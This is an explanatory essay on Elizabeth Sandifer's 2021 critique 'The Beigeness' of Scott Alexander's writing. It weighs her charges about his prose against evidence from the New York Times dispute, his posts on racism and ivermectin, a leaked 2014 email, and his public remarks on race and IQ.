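# Elizabeth Sandifer's "The Beigeness": A 2021 Critique of Scott Alexander's Writing

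## Sandifer, Alexander and the New York Times dispute

In February 2021, the critic Elizabeth Sandifer published "The Beigeness, or How to Kill People with Bad Writing: The Scott Alexander Method" on Eruditorum Press, the website she founded. The essay is about the prose of Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and now writes its successor, Astral Codex Ten. Sandifer holds that his long, bland posts make readers feel they are thinking hard while weak and sometimes harmful arguments go unnoticed. She wrote the essay a week after the New York Times ran an article about him, late in a dispute that had begun eight months earlier over whether the newspaper should print his surname.

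### Alexander and his blog

"Scott Alexander" is a pen name made up of the first and middle names of Scott Alexander Siskind. He studied philosophy at a liberal-arts college, went to medical school abroad and ended up in the San Francisco Bay Area, as Gideon Lewis-Kraus (2020) recounted in a New Yorker article about the blog. His first readers knew him from LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, started in 2009. Yudkowsky had come from Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of reasoning. Asterisk's *rat traps* traces the genre of "rationalist writing" to that blog's comments section. The people around these sites came to call themselves rationalists. They think that human beings reason badly by default and that practice can correct some of this.

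When Alexander started Slate Star Codex in 2013, the centre of the rationalist community moved there with him. By 2020 the blog had about 600,000 page views a month, and an e-book of the collected posts was about nine thousand pages long. He wrote reviews of medical research, book reviews, fiction and political argument, and sometimes put an "epistemic status" at the top of a post to tell readers how far he trusted his own conclusions. Lewis-Kraus credited him with making the rationalists see themselves as a subculture and with setting its norms. The main norm was what Alexander called the principle of charity, which holds that if an opponent's view looks stupid, you should first suspect that you have failed to understand it. He applied this principle very widely, including to the neoreactionaries, a far-right movement of online writers who reject democracy and equality, and this led to much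 of the later trouble.

Matthew Yglesias, in Slow Boring's *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics*, offered a possible explanation for the blog's appeal to people in technology. He suggested that investors and founders make their money by predicting well from poor information, and that the rationalist advice to take each claim on its own merits and collect every fact you can suits the way engineers already like to think. He also pointed out that the readership went well beyond technology. The columnists Ross Douthat and Ezra Klein read Slate Star Codex, and David Brooks quoted it in the New York Times. Alexander's audience has not shrunk since. In 2025 he and four others wrote "AI 2027", a widely read forecast of how advanced AI might arrive.

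### Sandifer and *Neoreaction a Basilisk*

Sandifer describes herself as an ex-academic in the humanities, and her earlier interests as a critic included Doctor Who and the comics writer Alan Moore. In 2016 she raised money on Kickstarter for *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a book about Yudkowsky, the neoreactionary blogger Curtis Yarvin (who wrote as "Mencius Moldbug") and the philosopher Nick Land. "Basilisk" refers to Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future superintelligent AI tortures the people who heard of the idea and did not help to build the AI.

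Some rationalists took the title of Sandifer's book as a smear, and it worried Yudkowsky too. Sandifer answered in May 2016 with a post on Eruditorum Press, *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*. "Eliezer Yudkowsky is not a neoreactionary," she wrote. She said he rejects the philosophy outright and offered to change any passage of the book that suggested otherwise. She noted that the book also discussed the anticolonial thinker Frantz Fanon and the socialist novelist China Miéville, and that nobody would conclude from this that Yarvin was a socialist.

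Sandifer justified discussing rationalists and neoreactionaries together mostly by listing connections between people. Yarvin had commented at Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky got his start, and both men had received money from the investor Peter Thiel. Michael Anissimov, a neoreactionary author, had named his blog More Right, an obvious reference to LessWrong. Alexander had written both a sympathetic summary of neoreaction and a well-known rebuttal of it, and she already complained that the rebuttal was too caught up in tiny details. She added that, according to many former members, a sizeable part of LessWrong in its busier days had been openly neoreactionary, and a larger part had been willing to listen.

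These ties are enough to justify treating the two groups in one book. They are much weaker evidence of how many rationalists shared neoreactionary views, since Sandifer had only the recollections of people she did not name to support that. She also cheerfully gave a literary reason for covering both groups. She needed a main character who wasn't evil, as Yarvin and Land seemed to her, and Yudkowsky suited her because she considered him a crackpot and liked crackpots.

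Sandifer sent review copies to anyone in either camp who wanted to attack the book, and collected the results in Eruditorum Press' *Basilisk a Reaction*. Yudkowsky asked people to stop discussing the book and replaced its title with the word "censored". The Tumblr writer nostalgebraist wrote a long series of posts with a mixed verdict, which led Sandifer to revise some passages in the manuscript. Another blogger, psybersecurity, wrote three posts about it. Sandifer called the main one a "good bad review" because he had understood what she was attempting and had sensible reasons for not enjoying it. A third blogger parodied her style in a review of about ten parts. Sandifer chose which responses to include, so the collection may flatter the book a little, but it shows that she and the rationalists were reading each other closely five years before "The Beigeness".

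### The surname

In June 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the New York Times, was preparing an article about Slate Star Codex. In early March, Alexander had told his readers to prepare for a possible catastrophe and had concluded, contrary to official advice at the time, that masks probably helped against the coronavirus. The available evidence suggests that Metz's article was meant to be friendly. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*, though critical of the Times, describes the article first planned as largely positive and concerned with those warnings. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*, wrote that he had spent a couple of hours on the phone with Metz and had assured nervous rationalists, including Alexander, that the reporter meant well.

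Then Metz told Alexander that he knew his real name and that Times policy required him to print it. Alexander objected. Psychiatrists try to keep their private lives from their patients, and he feared that his clinic might dismiss him and leave his patients stranded. He had also received death threats. He shared a house with ten people, including a three-year-old and an infant, and one of his commenters had recently reported a "swatting", a hoax call that sends armed police to someone's home. On 22 June he deleted the blog, reasoning that without it there would be no story, and left a single post in its place. He asked readers to write politely to the paper's technology editor.

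Within days, more than six thousand people had signed a petition asking the Times not to publish Alexander's real name. Lewis-Kraus lists the psychologist Steven Pinker, the philosopher Peter Singer, the economist Tyler Cowen and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among them; Aaronson later put the total at 8,000. The protest grew less polite. Balaji Srinivasan, an entrepreneur and investor, named Metz on Twitter and urged people in technology to stop speaking to the newspaper. Metz and his editor received many angry messages, and Metz later wrote that readers of the blog had shared his home address and phone number on Twitter.

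Anyone could find Alexander's surname with a little searching, which weakened his case, and he admitted that he had not guarded it well. Aaronson replied that a name some readers can dig up is different from a name in the New York Times. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed*, a survey of the controversy by one of the petition's five organisers, gives a fuller version of the argument. Therapists' ethical codes warn against having a second relationship with a client outside treatment. A popular blogger has thousands of readers who feel they know him, and some of them could become his patients. On this account, Alexander would probably have had to choose between blogging and treating patients eventually, but the choice was his to make.

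Lewis-Kraus, who had until recently written for the Times Magazine, was less sympathetic. "Doxxing" normally means exposing someone in order to hurt them, and Metz had proposed only to name the subject of an article. Lewis-Kraus also found it hard to believe that an experienced reporter would promise a "mostly positive" piece, as Alexander said Metz had. He raised the possibility that Alexander took the blog down because he feared what a reporter might find in it. Alexander later put the archive back online with his name attached, which counts somewhat against that guess.

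The Times published nothing that year. Alexander resigned from his clinic, set up a low-cost practice called Lorien Psychiatry, and in January 2021 began Astral Codex Ten on Substack, giving his full name in the first post. Readers quoted the post in a MetaFilter thread, *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex* (Sokka shot first, 2021). Alexander wrote that anonymity had let him feel safe and comfortable, but that he probably had not needed it to stay alive. He objected that the Times had assumed it had the right to name him and asked him to earn an exception, when he thought the newspaper should have had to show why the public needed to know.

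### "Silicon Valley's Safe Space"

Metz's article came out on 13 February 2021 under that title. He presented the blog as a way to understand how Silicon Valley thinks, and he discussed at length Alexander's more contentious opinions, such as that women were scarce in computing mainly because fewer of them were interested, and that some feminists resembled Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. He wrote that Alexander had denounced the neoreactionaries but had given them a platform. One sentence, which soon became the most disputed in the piece, linked Alexander to Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. Alexander replied the same day, saying that people "in the know" had warned him that the paper would punish him for embarrassing it.

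Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, made the most careful complaint. He objected to what Metz had insinuated through word choice and omission, though he did not think Metz had written anything false. Metz wrote that the blog "vanished" when he approached Alexander, which makes Alexander, a psychiatrist who had explained himself publicly, sound like a fugitive. Metz never mentioned the rationalists' early success on Covid, though he had told Aaronson it was part of what drew him to the subject. He wrote at length about rationalism as a path to extremism but left out the readers whom Alexander had talked out of voting for Donald Trump. Aaronson counted fourteen such points and said he had raised all of them with Metz beforehand. He was at first willing to speak to Metz again, but his commenters changed his mind.

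Yglesias, at Slow Boring, called Metz's article terrible. He reconstructed its argument as a bad syllogism: influential people in Silicon Valley read the blog, the blog contains views on race and gender that progressives dislike, therefore Silicon Valley is full of racism and sexism. He also thought Metz had missed the more radical part of the story, which was effective altruism, the movement that asks people to give much more to charity and to choose causes by measured results. But he also found Alexander's account of the newspaper's motives too conspiratorial, and said that a reporter looking for truly controversial statements about race on the blog could have found better examples than the one Metz used.

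Elizabeth Spiers, writing in *My New Band Is*, disputed the idea that the Times had acted out of malice. She had co-founded Gawker and edited the New York Observer, and in seventeen years of journalism she had seen an editor commission a deliberately negative piece only once, for a small celebrity item at a tabloid. Reporters at the Times, she wrote, "are not thinking about Scott or the site at all." She argued that people who have never been the subject of an article tend to notice only the parts they dislike and attribute them to ill will. Spiers read Slate Star Codex and subscribed to its successor. She granted that the article had not captured the blog's depth, which she attributed to the article's length. She also thought Metz was right to press the question of power: who can safely be an absolutist about free speech, and who is harmed by it.

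Will Wilkinson, a political writer with old friends among the rationalists, offered a milder defence on 19 February in "Gray Lady Steelman". He found the article neither very illuminating nor very objectionable, and asked Alexander's supporters to imagine the affair from Metz's position. In his account, a reporter proposes an ordinary story, his subject destroys a beloved website, and a crowd turns on the reporter. The reporter naturally wonders what the man was afraid of, and the offending posts end up in the article. This is a plausible reconstruction of Metz's thinking, though Wilkinson had no inside knowledge of it.

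Much of this was less of a disagreement than it looked. Spiers was rebutting a claim about motive, but Aaronson's fourteen points do not depend on that claim, since a reporter with no grudge can still choose true facts that add up to a misleading picture. The Scholar's Stage took roughly that position. It called talk of a "hit job" silly but said the article still misrepresented its subject, because Metz had fitted an unfamiliar subculture into a story his newspaper already liked to tell. Newcomer's *Weekend reading* agreed with Yglesias but doubted that he and the Times were as far apart as he supposed. Whether the distortion was serious is harder to settle and depends largely on what Alexander had written about race and neoreaction.

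Sandifer joined the dispute on the first day with a Twitter thread. A commenter on MetaFilter noticed that she and Aaronson, though on opposite sides, both complained that Metz had hinted at a great deal and spelled out little of it. She published "The Beigeness", a separate piece, on 20 February, a week after the article and a day after Wilkinson's defence. The Scholar's Stage lists it with Spiers and Wilkinson on the newspaper's side, which is only roughly accurate. Aaronson had protested that Metz never gave Alexander a few uninterrupted sentences in his own voice, which he was confident would win readers over, but Sandifer thought Alexander's prose was the problem.

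## The charge that Alexander's prose hides weak arguments

Sandifer calls the fault in Alexander's prose "beigeness". In her essay's thesis paragraph, which the blog Miniver quotes in *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024), she describes the prose as "logorrheic", or excessively wordy. She writes that in any one passage he says "not quite nothing, but very little". In her view, he offers "a litany of small bullshits", poor arguments that add up to a platitude at best and something very destructive at worst. He makes them at such length that a critic struggles to find the damning sentence, and she says this difficulty is "of course the point".

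There are four separate claims here, and it is possible to accept some without the rest.

The claim that the prose says little from moment to moment is the easiest to check. A reader can list what each paragraph of a long post adds, then see how much can be cut before a premise or a piece of evidence is lost. This test needs some care, because a second example may add nothing to the logic and still be what makes a newcomer understand the point. Blandness is a separate issue, since a dull paragraph can be full of information.

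To show that Alexander's small arguments are shoddy, a critic has to point to specific arguments and identify the steps or facts he got wrong or left out. This doesn't depend on his style, since a terse writer can argue just as badly.

The claim that length makes the faults hard to find is more interesting but harder to test. It requires evidence that readers miss a fault in the long version that they would have caught in a short one. A critic who goes through ten thousand words and finds no clear fault can also blame the prose, so that the lack of evidence begins to look like support. The claim is worth much only where someone has found the fault and can show why others overlooked it.

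Finally, Sandifer offers no evidence from Alexander himself, such as a letter or a draft, that concealment is the point. Her thesis paragraph has only the words "of course" in place of such evidence. She was less certain elsewhere. In a short list of what any overview of Alexander should contain, which the Miniver blogger also quotes, she said he was good at looking like an innocent speculator who only asks questions, and added that maybe he really is one. The Miniver blogger takes her to think that he may be a "useful idiot" for reactionaries, which would mean he isn't hiding anything. The claim is easier to defend if "the point" refers to what the style does for its readers, whatever Alexander intends, but that reading is hard to square with the word "Method" in the title.

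Sandifer also says she regards Alexander's prose as representative of a larger style. She describes the LessWrong community as hobbyists trying to reinvent academic disciplines from scratch, who occasionally frame a question an expert would have missed but mostly make well-documented errors. This suggests one reason such writing runs long. A writer who doesn't start from the existing literature has to build everything from first principles, which takes many words and looks like original thought.

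Asterisk considers a critical assessment of the whole genre long overdue, given the genre's influence in Silicon Valley. But the charge of beigeness doesn't necessarily apply to every writer in it. Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to found the genre, writes parables and sermons, and people who dislike them rarely call them bland.

### How Alexander says he writes

Alexander has said that a post takes him a couple of hours. He was working forty hours a week at the time and found it easy to fit the writing in, because it took little energy and he had, by his own account, no social life. He was puzzled that other people write so slowly. He said they can talk without preparation and writing isn't that different from speech, so they could just write down what they would have said.

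The Miniver blogger treats this as an admission that Alexander doesn't write carefully. It gives some support to the claim that the prose is thin, because talk is repetitive and someone who writes as fast as he talks has little time to cut. Someone writing that fast also has little time to check sources, although Alexander may have been counting only the typing, not the reading he did beforehand.

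The same remark also counts against the idea that Alexander hides weak arguments on purpose. Spreading a bad argument over several thousand words so that nobody notices it would probably take a long time. If he writes the way he speaks, any concealment is more likely to be a habit than a plan. Critics who call him sloppy because he writes fast can't easily also claim that his prose is deliberately deceptive.

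But Alexander has also thought about technique. In "Nonfiction Writing Advice", a 2016 post on Slate Star Codex, he told writers to break text into small chunks, vary what they do, scatter small jokes through a piece and give concrete examples. He also told them to make clear how each sentence connects to the next, address objections before readers raise them, give ideas short, memorable names and work out whom they are trying to convince.

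Much of this advice makes an argument easier to check, because readers can question a stated reason or disagree with a concrete example. But it is also advice on how to keep people reading and persuade them, and a reader who is enjoying a post has less reason to stop and examine a weak step. Admirers say Alexander keeps them absorbed in abstract, technical subjects that would normally be tiring to read about, which is close to the experience that worries Sandifer. They credit his clarity, while she thinks he gives them the sensation of following an argument without much of an argument to follow. Both can be right about different posts, but readers can't tell which posts those are from their enjoyment or suspicion alone.

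### "Against Murderism"

Alexander's 2017 post "Against Murderism," about how to define racism, is a good test of this charge because he and a critic disagreed about what the long post contained. Alexander sets out definitions by motive (an irrational hatred of some race), by belief (the view that some race is inferior, especially by nature), and by consequences (anything that harms minorities, intentionally or not).

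Alexander then tests the definitions on invented people, asking after each story whether the person is racist. Bob is a mayor who has to save money on buses and cuts the least-used route, which happens to serve a mostly black neighbourhood. Eric runs a restaurant in a town where white people refuse to eat beside black people, and because he cares only about profit, he puts a sign in the window and turns black customers away. The definitions give conflicting answers, and some of the answers are hard to accept. For example, Bob is racist if racism is defined by consequences, and Eric is not if it is defined by motive.

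The title comes from an analogy. Suppose people explained killings by "murderism", the belief that murder is good. They could point to thousands of murders a year as proof that it was widespread, but they would have explained nothing, since people kill for money or out of jealousy and hardly ever because they approve of murder. Alexander thinks "racism" often serves as the same sort of empty explanation. He thinks this is dangerous because you can bargain with people who have reasons, even bad ones, but if you believe your opponents are moved by pure hatred, you can only fight them. The post ends by defending liberalism as a way to prevent civil war.

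The left-wing magazine Current Affairs said Alexander had ignored the standard counterargument. He replied in 2018 that he had spent 2,070 words on it.

This strongly rebuts the claim that he "ignored" the subject. If the post's length hid anything, it hurt Alexander by hiding his reply from a critic who would have wanted to attack it. But a word count shows only that he raised the subject, not that he dealt with it well, and offering length as proof of thought is close to the habit that Sandifer complains about.

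Anyone who defines racism by motives has to answer the view that it can exist in institutions and their results without anybody's hatred behind it. Alexander does discuss the definition by consequences, which looks like that view, but his test cases are all about individuals, and after each he asks whether that one person is racist. People who hold the institutional view mostly don't care whether Bob is racist. They want to know why the black neighbourhood has a bus route that so few people use, whether an earlier decision about housing or roads contributed, and who will be stranded when the route goes. These questions can't come up in Alexander's example because it starts with Bob's budget.

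The murder analogy has a gap too. Several states have openly organised themselves around white supremacy, but none has ever organised itself around the principle that murder is good. Alexander can answer that he is describing how people use the word about their neighbours and political opponents today, and that few people now avow white supremacy. This is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion narrower than the title.

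The post's length helps its argument, because without the stories the three definitions would be a dry list and few readers would notice how badly the everyday use of "racism" fits any of them. But the stories also rely on an assumption that Alexander never defends, that racism is primarily something true or false of a person. By the sixth story, the question of whether someone is racist has become so familiar that it no longer looks like a choice. This gives some support to Sandifer's view that a reader can absorb a weak step without noticing. However, anyone who asks what the stories have in common will see the assumption in a minute or two, so the post is poor evidence that smoking guns are hard to find. The post also says more than "very little", since it contains a thesis, an analogy and a prediction about politics, all of which could be wrong.

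### Errors that others found

The Miniver blogger supports Sandifer's charge by citing two other critics who looked for mistakes in Alexander's writing. Kevin Drum, a political blogger, compared two things Alexander had written about the US Food and Drug Administration. In one, Alexander called its staff smart and caring and said they usually carry out their mandate well, so exceptions such as the approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab make the news. In the other, he said the agency does stupid and destructive things every hour of every day. Drum couldn't see how the same person could write both, and added that Alexander had kept using an example he knew was wrong.

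The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because an agency that makes thousands of decisions could get most of them right and still do something foolish every day. But a reader who saw only one statement would get a very different picture from a reader who saw only the other, and this is a fair criticism of Alexander. It is an odd example of beigeness, however, because the harsher passage is a rant with a swear word in it. The inconsistency was hidden because the two statements appeared in separate posts, and few readers of a prolific blogger compare his posts.

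The other critic, Alexandros Marinos, went much further. He worked through a long piece by Alexander on ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some people promoted as a Covid treatment, and says he found 98 errors and misrepresentations. By his count, more than forty were plain factual mistakes, such as a number miscopied from a paper, and all but perhaps one of the errors counted against the drug.

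Alexander conceded some of this. He had suggested that a group of Israeli researchers had hidden their main result, probably because it was negative, when it was positive and was reported in their paper's abstract. Marinos says it took him almost a year to get this corrected. In February 2023 he also told Alexander that two charts in a follow-up post left out many of the studies they were supposed to cover. One showed 14 studies instead of 48. According to Marinos, both charts were still uncorrected more than a year later.

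Marinos is a party to the dispute, having argued that Alexander treated the evidence for ivermectin unfairly. Large trials, including TOGETHER, found no meaningful benefit from the drug in Covid patients, so Alexander seems to have reached roughly the right conclusion despite getting many details wrong. But errors that nearly all lean in one direction are a bad sign in any review of evidence, and this case is closer than "Against Murderism" to what Sandifer describes. People trusted the ivermectin piece because it looked thorough, and it took an unusually stubborn reader to discover how much of the detail was wrong.

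Even so, the detail let Marinos find the errors. Alexander had gone through the studies one at a time and said what he thought was wrong with each, so Marinos could check his claims against the same papers. A two-paragraph dismissal of ivermectin would have contained far fewer errors, but it would have given a critic almost nothing to check. Alexander also keeps a public list of his mistakes, which had 57 entries when Marinos counted and credits Marinos with finding several of them. Marinos considers the list misleading because Alexander was calling him a conspiracy theorist while he was finding those errors. But a writer trying to hide his faults would be unlikely to keep such a list.

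### Replies and later judgements

Direct replies to "The Beigeness" from rationalists are hard to find, perhaps partly because of its timing. In February 2021 Alexander's defenders were focused on the New York Times, and most essays on both sides were about what a reporter owes his subject rather than about prose style. The Scholar's Stage said Elizabeth Spiers had made the most compelling case for the newspaper and mentioned Sandifer only as someone who had "weighed in as well".

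The American Conservative's *On Writing Around Censors* came out of the same dispute and bears on Sandifer's argument, though it isn't a reply to it. It argues that a censorious society loses, among other things, clarity of writing and with it clarity of thought. But it also suggests that oblique writing, if done with enough care, can clarify thinking and perhaps even uncover truth. A defender of Alexander could use this to grant that he sometimes writes obliquely but deny that he does so to hide bad arguments. He might be trying to discuss something without losing his job. However, a writer who finishes a post in a couple of hours may not take the care this defense requires. Oblique writing is also harder to criticize, whatever the writer's motive.

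The essay has lasted best among people who already distrusted Alexander. The Miniver blogger has "quibbles" with some of Sandifer's criticisms but accepts her central point, and calls the prose a kind of "anti-rigor" whose form obscures its worst implications. Other hostile readers recommend the essay as the best account of his rhetoric, but often describe a slightly different fault. They say that he leads up to an ugly conclusion by analogy and suggestion, then disowns it in the last paragraph, so that readers absorb the idea while he can deny endorsing it. This charge is easier to test than beigeness, because a reader can check whether the disavowal in the last paragraph answers the argument before it.

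Alexander's critics also disagree about whether he writes badly. Sandifer put "Bad Writing" in her title. Marinos calls him an unreliable narrator and an excellent author, and concludes that being convinced by him is to be expected and is no reason to trust him. Some readers who dislike Alexander's politics as much as Sandifer does insist that he is extremely good at what he does, and that critics who pretend otherwise will never understand his following. They suspect that he meets a need in his readers by making a view they were already drawn to, and half ashamed of, feel like the reluctant conclusion of a kind and patient man. If they are right, the blandness that Sandifer noticed reassures his readers, and shorter posts would work nearly as well.

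## The charge about race and neoreaction

In the thesis paragraph of "The Beigeness", Sandifer writes that Alexander's bad arguments can add up to "something deeply destructive". She doesn't specify there what they destroy, or whom the bad writing in her title kills. She was more specific in her short list of points that any good overview of Alexander must include, which the Miniver blogger quotes in *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024).

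Sandifer's list has three points. The first is that Alexander came out of LessWrong, where hobbyists reinvent academic disciplines. The second is that he belongs to a part of that community that fell for "pseudoscientific ideas about the genetics of race". Sandifer thinks people should dismiss these ideas as they dismiss climate denial, and says white supremacists routinely exploit the community's tolerance of them. The third is that Alexander's blog has created a community that is "extremely fertile grounds for white nationalist recruitment", and that he cannot plausibly claim not to know this. She adds that anyone who writes about him without making all this clear will probably send curious readers to that community and so help the recruiters. The Miniver blogger doesn't date the list. It reads like advice to journalists, so it may come from the Twitter thread Sandifer posted on 13 February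 2021, the day the New York Times article appeared.

According to a commenter at The Scholar's Stage, Sandifer, Metz and others see Alexander as a secret neoreactionary racist who lures readers to the far right. That view combines three claims: that he holds these beliefs, that he hid them, and that his blog drew readers to the far right. In her list, Sandifer makes the first claim only about race, and she allows that he may be as innocent as he looks. The evidence is much stronger for some of the three claims than for others.

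### The two essays of 2013

In March 2013, soon after he started Slate Star Codex, Alexander published "Reactionary Philosophy in an Enormous, Planet-Sized Nutshell". He presented neoreactionary thought as persuasively as he could, including an argument that corporal punishment is better than the present system. Rationalists call this "steelmanning", or building the strongest version of a view before answering it. He answered it that October in "The Anti-Reactionary FAQ", a very long post that checked neoreactionary claims about crime, monarchy and the supposed decline of civilisation against the historical record.

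In 2016, Sandifer complained at Eruditorum Press about the refutation's tiny details. She wanted a critique of the big picture, and thought the summary had handled the big picture better than the refutation did.

Her complaint has some merit. If you argue with a monarchist about crime statistics, you have more or less agreed that those statistics could settle whether people should have a vote. But the neoreactionaries made many factual claims, and readers impressed by them needed somebody to check them. Her complaint is also nearly the opposite of her 2021 objection that Alexander's prose had too little in it.

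People who defend Alexander often cite the FAQ. Even RationalWiki, a website largely hostile to Yudkowsky's circle, says in its article *Scott Alexander* that the FAQ is generally regarded as the definitive takedown of neoreaction, though it notes that he later retracted some of his points. The article also criticizes his list of recommended blogs for being full of neoreactionaries, which it attributes to his knowing many of them personally.

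The FAQ is good evidence that Alexander rejects monarchy and feudalism. It is much weaker evidence about his views on race, because someone can reject monarchy and still accept neoreactionary claims about IQ. As the Miniver blogger points out, Alexander also ended his case against neoreactionaries by saying that some were making points about society "that need to be said" and that a few had good policy proposals, which the talk of absolute monarchs discredited.

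### The email to Topher Brennan

In February 2021, after Alexander had accused Metz of dishonesty, Topher Brennan, an internet acquaintance, published an email that he said Alexander had sent him in 2014. Brennan had been criticising the rationalists for their relations with neoreactionaries, and Alexander wrote to explain why he thought the neoreactionaries were worth his time.

He began with "HBD", or human biodiversity, the label used by people who believe races differ genetically in intelligence and other traits. According to the text the Miniver blogger reproduces, Alexander called it "probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct". He asked Brennan never to tell anyone he had said this, and wrote that if Brennan did, Alexander would probably leave the internet forever or seek "some sort of horrible revenge".

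He thought the subject mattered because he suspected that controversy over race had helped discredit IQ tests, leaving college degrees as the measure of a person's worth and pushing everyone into four years of college and many into debt. He asked Brennan to fill in the gaps in this argument. He also credited a neoreactionary with alerting him to a tenfold rise in crime over the past century. He wrote that RationalWiki was steadily mediocre and never taught him anything, while the neoreactionaries produced a stream of garbage with "occasional nuggets of absolute gold". He said the garbage didn't matter because he could tune it out.

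In the email, Alexander also explains why he criticised neoreactionaries in public. His blog got about five times as many hits when he wrote about them or about gender. He hoped criticism would improve the movement by getting it to drop monarchy and feudalism, and thought this was already working. He also wanted to spread the good parts of their thought to other readers. He wrote that becoming a reactionary himself would be stupid and would make it harder to reach those readers.

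Alexander does not seem to have confirmed that he wrote the email. David Thorstad's *Human Biodiversity (Part 4: Astral Codex Ten)*, a critical account of Alexander's engagement with the idea, opens with the email and labels it "alleged". Thorstad had asked publicly whether anyone could credibly deny that it was genuine, and nobody had. He also wrote to Alexander, who declined to comment. But the Miniver blogger quotes a Medium essay by Kiera Havens, who says that Alexander posted a "categorical denial" on another of his websites. Havens's account doesn't give the wording, so Alexander may have been denying her description of the email (a strategy for making hereditarian ideas mainstream) rather than having written it.

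The email is probably genuine. A forger would be unlikely to write at such length, or to include asides about mutual friends and a passing mention of a McDonald's article that a commenter had sent Alexander the day before. If the email were forged, Alexander would also have every reason to say so clearly and often.

If the email is genuine, then in 2014 Alexander leaned towards some version of the view that races differ genetically in intelligence. It is hard to tell how strong a version, because "non-provably not-correct" is a very low bar and he used the label loosely enough to include *Albion's Seed*, a history of British settlers in America. The email is also the best evidence that he hid something from his readers, even if he had an understandable reason, since a psychiatrist who said this in public could easily have lost his job.

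Alexander's critics disagree about what else it shows. Jeff Eaton, who writes about far-right ideology, thinks it shows that Alexander took information from neoreactionaries credulously and avoided associating with them partly to protect his credibility, not because he condemned their conclusions. Eaton's reading doesn't account for the word "stupid". The Miniver blogger thinks Alexander's liberalism is sincere and cannot believe that he wrote his attacks on neoreaction only as a smokescreen. On this reading, Alexander's mistake was to think he could ignore the garbage.

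Another critic, Aelkus, points out that Alexander should have known better, because some of his best writing is about how persuasive cranks can be. Race science enthusiasts care far more about the subject than almost anyone who argues with them. They bring many graphs and studies and will dispute every line. An intelligent amateur who goes through their material on his own may well come away half convinced, simply because he hasn't seen the specialists' answers.

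### Charles Murray

Metz did not cite the email and may not have seen it. His article, including its disputed sentence about Murray, relied on Alexander's public posts. As quoted in the MetaFilter thread by Sokka shot first, Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Murray in one post, and described Murray as claiming a link between race and IQ. In the next sentence, Metz added that Alexander had elsewhere pointed out Murray's belief that black people are genetically less intelligent than white people.

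Alexander objected to this in his statement of the same day. He said he had agreed with Murray about poverty and had separately noted that Murray held offensive views on race. He said the Times had put the two together to suggest that he shared those views.

The 2016 post sorts positions on poverty into quadrants. Alexander wrote that Murray was the only public figure he could think of in his own quadrant, and that neither of them "would dare reduce all class differences to heredity". A commenter at The Scholar's Stage said that the two men had agreed on a guaranteed income, which is an entirely different issue from race and one people associate more with the left than the right. The commenter is right that the agreement wasn't about race, but the remark about heredity suggests that both men thought genes explained some of the differences between classes, so the post was closer to Murray's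 usual subject than this defence implies.

Metz's description of the post was still misleading, because a reader who didn't click on the link would have wrongly assumed that Alexander had endorsed Murray on race. Brennan answered that this hardly mattered, because readers who inferred that Alexander was more sympathetic to the far right than he admitted were correct. Brennan may have been right about Alexander, but Metz's evidence didn't show it.

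### What Alexander has said in public

Alexander had commented on genes and intelligence before 2021. In 2017 he linked to an article about the "hereditarian left" and said the phrase was "as close to a useful self-identifier as I'm going to get". The article's main claims were that genetic differences predict some of the differences between individuals in things like reasoning and school achievement, and that this gives nobody greater worth as a person. The first claim covered only people "within ancestrally homogeneous populations".

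If you sow two handfuls of mixed seed, one in rich soil and one in poor, genes may explain the differences in height within each plot, but the soil explains the difference between the plots. Similarly, genes can explain a lot of the variation in test scores among white Americans and among black Americans without explaining any of the gap between the two averages. Someone can therefore belong to the hereditarian left and reject human biodiversity entirely.

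Alexander's other public remarks went further. The Miniver blogger quotes Havens, who notes that Alexander wrote a long post on Slate Star Codex about the high average IQ of Ashkenazi Jews and called a genetic theory of it "really compelling". He also wrote there that he liked both a basic income and eugenics, but that making the income conditional on sterilisation was too close to coercion. In 2020 he asked readers to help Steve Hsu, a physicist and university administrator, and praised him for teaching thousands of people about genetics. The Miniver blogger describes Hsu as openly aligned with white nationalists and promoters of racist pseudoscience.

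Alexander's most direct statement came in 2024, when he reviewed *The Origins of Woke* by the right-wing writer Richard Hanania. He suspected Hanania of believing in "race realism", the idea that races differ genetically in intelligence, and of thinking it unwise to say so. Alexander wrote that he was generally against exposing people who believed this, since they should be free to hide beliefs that others would punish them for. He said that he sympathised with some of these positions himself and put "medium probability on some weak forms of them".

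This is close to what the email says, ten years later and under his own name. Whatever he concealed in 2014, he no longer conceals it completely, although a parenthesis in a review of more than seven thousand words is easy to miss. He also didn't say what he meant by "some weak forms", which could be anything from a difference of a point or two on some test to something much larger.

In January 2025 Alexander returned to the subject in a post called "How To Stop Worrying And Learn To Love Lynn's National IQ Estimates". Richard Lynn, a psychologist who called himself a scientific racist, had published average IQs for most countries, including some as low as 60 or 70 in Africa. Other researchers had long criticised him for relying on small and unrepresentative samples, and many scholars also distrust his motives. Alexander argued that the low figures were more plausible than they sound, and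 that poor nutrition, disease and bad schooling could explain much of the difference without genetics.

The following month he congratulated Hanania because the Trump administration had adopted his proposals, including the repeal of an executive order against discrimination by federal contractors. The Miniver blogger finds this odious but allows that it could be a backhanded compliment, and the original review had mocked much of Hanania's reasoning. Also in February 2025, Alexander attacked the administration's cuts to the civil service for driving out capable people, and said diversity programmes had done the same by "purging high-IQ civil servants". He offered no evidence for the comparison in that passage. He didn't mention race either, but a suspicious reader would understandably think of it.

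### Thorstad's account and the science

Thorstad is a philosophy professor whose blog, Reflective Altruism, criticises the effective altruism movement. His account of Alexander is part of a series about human biodiversity and covers both Astral Codex Ten and Alexander's earlier writing. The subject has little to do with effective altruists' usual causes, but it keeps coming up among writers they read and admire. When someone shared the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it started an argument.

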